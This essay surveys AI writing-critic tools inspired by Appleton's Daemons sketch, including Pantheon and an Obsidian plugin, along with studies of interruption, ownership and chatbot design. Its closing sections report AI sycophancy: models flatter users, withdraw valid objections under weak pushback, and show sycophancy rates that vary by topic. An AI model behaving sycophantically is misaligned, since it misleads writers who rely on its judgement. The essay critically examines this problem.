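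The biggest difference is who writes the instructions. In *Programmable Notes*, users write them, because Appleton thought developers could never anticipate everyone's way of working. By 2023 she wanted designers to write the prompts and hide them from users. The technology may explain some of this change. A rule that shows an old note every Monday does the same thing each time, and its author can immediately see whether it works, whereas a prompt needs a lot of testing. Daemons keeps a little of the earlier idea by letting users assign the characters.

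*Programmable Notes* also contains an early version of Epi's menu. Appleton admired tools in Elicit, which she later joined, that could clarify a concept, suggest counter-arguments, rephrase a sentence or help the user be more specific. "Sometimes you just need a wall to bounce ideas off," she wrote. She thought it "pointless to worry" that such tools would do too much of people's thinking, because rephrasing a sentence is so far from writing an insightful essay. Soon afterwards she was using Moonbeam to produce a whole essay with a few clicks. Since models can do this, only the designer's choice of commands limits a tool like Epi to small tasks, and Appleton's list doesn't include writing the next paragraph. The elaborator in Daemons comes closer to doing that, because expanding on a point the writer hasn't explained means supplying some of the thought.

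## What people built, and whether AI critics help writers

Appleton published screenshots of Daemons, but no tool people could write in. Others have since built several such tools. Two credit her by name, but in both the writer normally has to ask for comments, whereas Daemons would offer them unasked.

### The versions that credit Appleton

The click-operated prototype from The Data Savvy Corner has a devil's advocate that asks for evidence, a grammar enthusiast and a clarity coach. Each highlights the relevant passages. The prototype's maker calls it "rough around the edges".

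A plugin for the note-taking app Obsidian is much more complete. In *AI Editors*, Dubois names Appleton's essay as an inspiration and says the plugin's core philosophy, bringing the model to the writing instead of sending the writer to a chat window, "is hers". The plugin comes with seven characters, including a devil's advocate, a fact checker and a "Beginner Reader", and users can rewrite the prompt behind each one. Each comment highlights the words it refers to. If a comment suggests new wording, the writer sees the old and new text together and can accept or dismiss the change.

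Dubois also fills some gaps in the sketch. A history tab keeps old comments, so a serious objection doesn't disappear when the writer ignores it. When characters review a draft as a group, a scorecard shows where they disagreed. The commands for selected text include most of Epi's, such as finding evidence and identifying assumptions. They also include "continue writing", so with one click a writer can have the tool write the text instead of criticizing it.

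The plugin has a "daemon mode", in which the characters update their comments after the writer pauses, but Dubois leaves it off by default. There are good reasons for this, since with a hosted model each review costs money and sends the note to an outside company, but it means that writers get no criticism unless they ask for it.

### How Pantheon works

Two other tools comment without being asked, and neither maker mentions Appleton. Sivakumar's *A rubber duck AI for writing* shows a prototype in which questions pop up beside the text as the user types. He didn't want AI to write for him, so the prototype only asks questions.

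The other is Pantheon, which its makers introduced in *Pantheon Interface*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. They call its characters daemons and say that at worst the app is "a rubber duck". The overlap with Appleton's essay is large, but programmers already used both terms, and when a reader objected to the name, the makers cited Greek mythology and background programs. They may well have had the idea independently.

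A Pantheon user types one short thought at a time, as in a diary, without waiting for a reply. If the woman who wants her library to drop its fines typed out her argument this way, the software would pick a daemon at random to comment on one of her thoughts.

Each daemon consists of a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets its character, and a list of further prompts that the software sends to the model one at a time, getting an answer to each. In the default daemons, the model first generates a long list of possible comments, then narrows it down in response to later prompts. The letter writer sees only the final answer unless she clicks on it to read all the steps. Pantheon therefore contains a chatbot conversation in which the designer wrote the human's messages in advance.

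The daemon can read the thought it is commenting on and the earlier thoughts in the same line of thinking, but not any comments, including its own. Even here, people sometimes want to ask a direct question and get an answer. The makers added an "Ask AI" button for this, so that users would never have to paste their thoughts into a separate chatbot.

### What went wrong in Pantheon

The makers first tried a "daemon manager" to choose which character should speak. It kept favouring the same ones, and the makers' attempts to correct this became "increasingly convoluted", so they settled on choosing at random.

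Choosing daemons at random is fair only over a long session. With five daemons and ten comments, there is an 11% chance that the devil's advocate never comments and a 48% chance that at least one daemon doesn't. A reader suggested going through a shuffled list instead, which would give each daemon exactly two turns. But the grammar daemon would still get its turn when nothing was wrong with the grammar.

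Daemons also got stuck on the same stock responses. They had no access to their earlier comments, which probably made this worse. The makers responded by having the later prompts favour surprising comments. But a reader who looked through the steps found that many of the discarded questions were better than the ones that survived. He had wanted simple follow-up questions about his ideas, and these had scored badly because they were obvious. The makers had noticed the same thing.

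This is a serious weakness in a critic. The best question to ask the letter writer is probably why anyone would return a book on time without a fine. A filter for surprise might well remove that question because it is also the most obvious one, but she has overlooked it and needs to hear it.

### Letting writers decide when to be interrupted

*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets writers decide when its AI "partners" comment. Of these tools, it is the closest to a tested version of Daemons. The writer gives each partner a role, one or more events that might prompt a comment, such as a pause, and a condition the text must meet before the partner comments. For example, an evidence partner might check the draft whenever the writer pauses, but comment only if a claim lacks support. The condition matters because writers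 pause to concentrate or reread as well as when they are stuck.

Sixteen people used the tool for a week. They set up partners to help with difficulties they expected to have. While writing, they often ignored the comments to keep their flow, but the ones they used gave them ideas or helped them monitor their own work. They found comments less intrusive when these took up little space and didn't tell them what to do. That supports Appleton's guess that writers can tolerate unrequested comments that are easy to ignore. But Zhang and colleagues set out to learn how people would use such partners, not to measure whether the writing improved.

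Their review of earlier work shows how recent this research is. In 2024, Benharrak and colleagues let writers define AI characters, but the characters gave feedback only when asked. In a 2026 experiment by Yin and colleagues, a person playing the AI offered suggestions to someone writing a story. The suggestions helped with creativity, which shows that well-chosen interruptions can be useful. Because a person chose them, the experiment doesn't show whether a model could choose them well.

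*Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) also provides some evidence against interrupting, since people reading documents preferred to select the passage for an AI note themselves. This preference may not extend to writers, because a reader who selects a puzzling passage knows what she wants explained, while a writer often doesn't know which of her sentences is weak.

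### Comparisons with ordinary chat

No study appears to compare daemons with a chatbot on the same writing task. Existing studies each test part of the idea.

*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared a chat window with a system that attaches AI comments to the words they concern. With attached comments, writers made more targeted revisions and felt more control and ownership, but had to put in more mental effort. This is good evidence for Wattenberger's complaint that chat separates answers from the work. It is weaker evidence about Daemons, because the writers had to request the comments and no characters were involved.

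In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) kept the chat window and made it harder to use. They asked 24 people to each write eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on general topics such as nuclear power. Each person wrote one with ordinary ChatGPT, one alone, and one with each of six modified chatbots. After each paragraph, participants rated how strongly they felt it was their own, from 1 to 5.

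| Condition | What was different | Average ownership |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Nothing | 2.00 |
| Hold Reveal | The reply shows only while the user holds down four keys | 3.00 |
| User Echo | The user drafts an answer before the model replies | 3.04 |
| Timer Lockout | The reply shows for 15 seconds at a time | 3.21 |
| Less is More | Each reply is one sentence | 3.38 |
| Think Multiplier | Prompts need 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the prompt | 3.92 |
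| Elenchus | The model only asks questions | 4.25 |
| Writing alone | No model | 4.71 |

Elenchus is the closest to a devil's advocate. Later in the session, after doing arithmetic to clear their short-term memory, participants tried to reproduce the paragraphs they had written. They scored about 0.78 out of 1 for the paragraph written with Elenchus and 0.38 for the one written with ChatGPT. When asked to pick out their own sentence from three decoys, 96% got it right for the Elenchus paragraph and 63% for the ChatGPT one. One participant said of Elenchus that "you do almost all the reflection yourself."

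The average paragraph took about three minutes to write with ChatGPT and six with Elenchus. All six modified chatbots increased the workload, and the extra work wasn't always useful. One participant got around the minimum prompt length by typing strings of repeated letters. Another already knew what to argue and found the questions frustrating because they didn't provide supporting facts. Many participants wanted to be able to switch between questions and direct help.

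People who wrote alone felt the most ownership, remembered the most (0.88), and finished faster than with any of the six modified chatbots (last row of the table). That is awkward for anyone designing an AI critic, because a writer who wants to own and remember her paragraph is better off without a chatbot. Designers would have to show that a critic leads to better arguments, but Chen and Gero didn't grade the paragraphs. They also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a current one might ask better questions.

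Elenchus is also a chatbot. Changing how the model responded doubled the ownership rating without replacing the chat window. So some of the benefit Appleton hoped for may come from giving the model a critical role, wherever its comments appear.

Two other papers support criticism in general. *It makes you think* (2025) tested "provocations", AI-written critiques of AI suggestions, on 24 people drawing up shortlists. The critiques prompted some of them to think critically and reflect on their own thinking, but these effects were qualitative, and the paper left measuring them to future research. Sarkar (2024), who wants AI to act as a provocateur, cites a finding that "black hat" chatbots, designed to find fault, led to better ideas in design work. He also warns that constant criticism would frustrate people, which fits what the participants said about Elenchus.

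### Do characters make the software seem too human?

Some critics of chat think it encourages people to treat a model as a person. mvyleteljr argues that people talk to their loved ones in message windows and bring the same habits to a model, which then feels more human than it is. *AI Is Not Your Friend* (Caulfield, 2025) blames "opinionated" chatbots for ruining AI's potential. Daemons removes the message window but adds personalities, so it may be no improvement.

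A writer does know what kind of comment to expect from a character. If the character is called a devil's advocate, she knows its job is to object and can discount its comments accordingly. She gets no such warning from a chatbot's friendly, general-purpose voice.

A bigger risk is that writers may mistake feedback from several characters for independent opinions. Characters that run on the same model probably share its blind spots, so if the devil's advocate, the fact checker and the beginner reader all dislike a sentence, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three people. The letter writer may still feel outvoted three to one. The scorecard in Dubois's plugin makes this mistake easier because it gives a verdict for each character and one overall. Users can assign different models to different characters, which should help a little.

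The characters are also optional. Sivakumar's prototype just puts questions beside the text, and a writer would learn as much from a label such as "missing evidence" as from a name and a personality. Appleton's cheerleader is harder to replace, because a compliment means little unless it seems to come from someone.

### Can a model that flatters people play devil's advocate?

In 2025, Appleton returned to the subject in *A Treatise on AI Chatbots Undermining the Enlightenment*, where she argues for "more intellectually challenging companions". According to Liminal Notes' *AI enlightenment sycophancy*, she argues that chatbots flatter their users, reward passivity, and fail to develop the sceptical judgement that Enlightenment thinkers prized.

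Her essay draws on an argument by the historian David Bell, published in *The New York Times* that August. Delight Springs' *A.I. Is Shedding Enlightenment Values* (2025) reproduces a long extract. Bell says that readers of a book follow its lead and have to answer its questions and put their convictions at risk, whereas the user leads a chatbot. ChatGPT had often told him that he had asked a great question, but never that he had asked the wrong one. He finds this unsurprising in a commercial product, which makes money by giving people more of what they already like. He could have ChatGPT challenge him, but he would have to ask it to.

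A commentary published by O'Reilly replies that people are free to argue with an AI-written essay as they would with Voltaire, and that whether they do is up to them. That's true, but Bell's point is about what happens when they don't. Daemons answers him better because the software raises objections before the writer asks. The two tools that credit Appleton fall short of that standard in their normal settings, since the writer still has to ask.

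Asking a model for criticism works, at least sometimes. In *If you want LLMs to push you intellectually*, Carrigan (2026) describes a standing instruction that tells Claude to give the strongest objection before agreeing with him. He had to tone down the first version because about 20% of the time the criticism was so devastating that it got in the way of developing the idea.

But a model that objects because it was prompted to may still be sycophantic. Suppose a devil's advocate objects to 95% of weak sentences and 90% of sound ones. If half the sentences in a draft are weak, an objection raises the chance that a given sentence is weak from 50% to only 51%, so the writer still has to judge whether the objection is right.

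Sycophancy does more damage when a writer argues back. In Dubois's plugin, she can reply to a comment, and the character then either withdraws it or defends it. A sycophantic model will withdraw good objections in response to bad arguments, leaving her more confident than before. She can test for this by giving a deliberately poor reply to an objection she knows is right. Pantheon mostly avoids the problem because its daemons aren't shown their own comments, so they can't retract them.

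Current models give way more often on some subjects than on others. In May 2026, Willison quoted results from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An automatic classifier judged, among other things, whether Claude kept its position when challenged and whether its praise matched the merit of the idea. These were requests for personal advice, so the rates for comments on a draft could be quite different. Still, a writer who wants criticism of a personal essay about her faith or her marriage has more reason to be careful than one writing about most other subjects.

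An AI that agrees less isn't always better, either. In *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, Caulfield recalls asking an AI tool for the cast of a film scene that was on his screen. The tool insisted that the scene didn't exist and that he had probably misremembered it. He could see that it was wrong, but a writer may have nothing to check against when an AI devil's advocate disputes something she remembers correctly.
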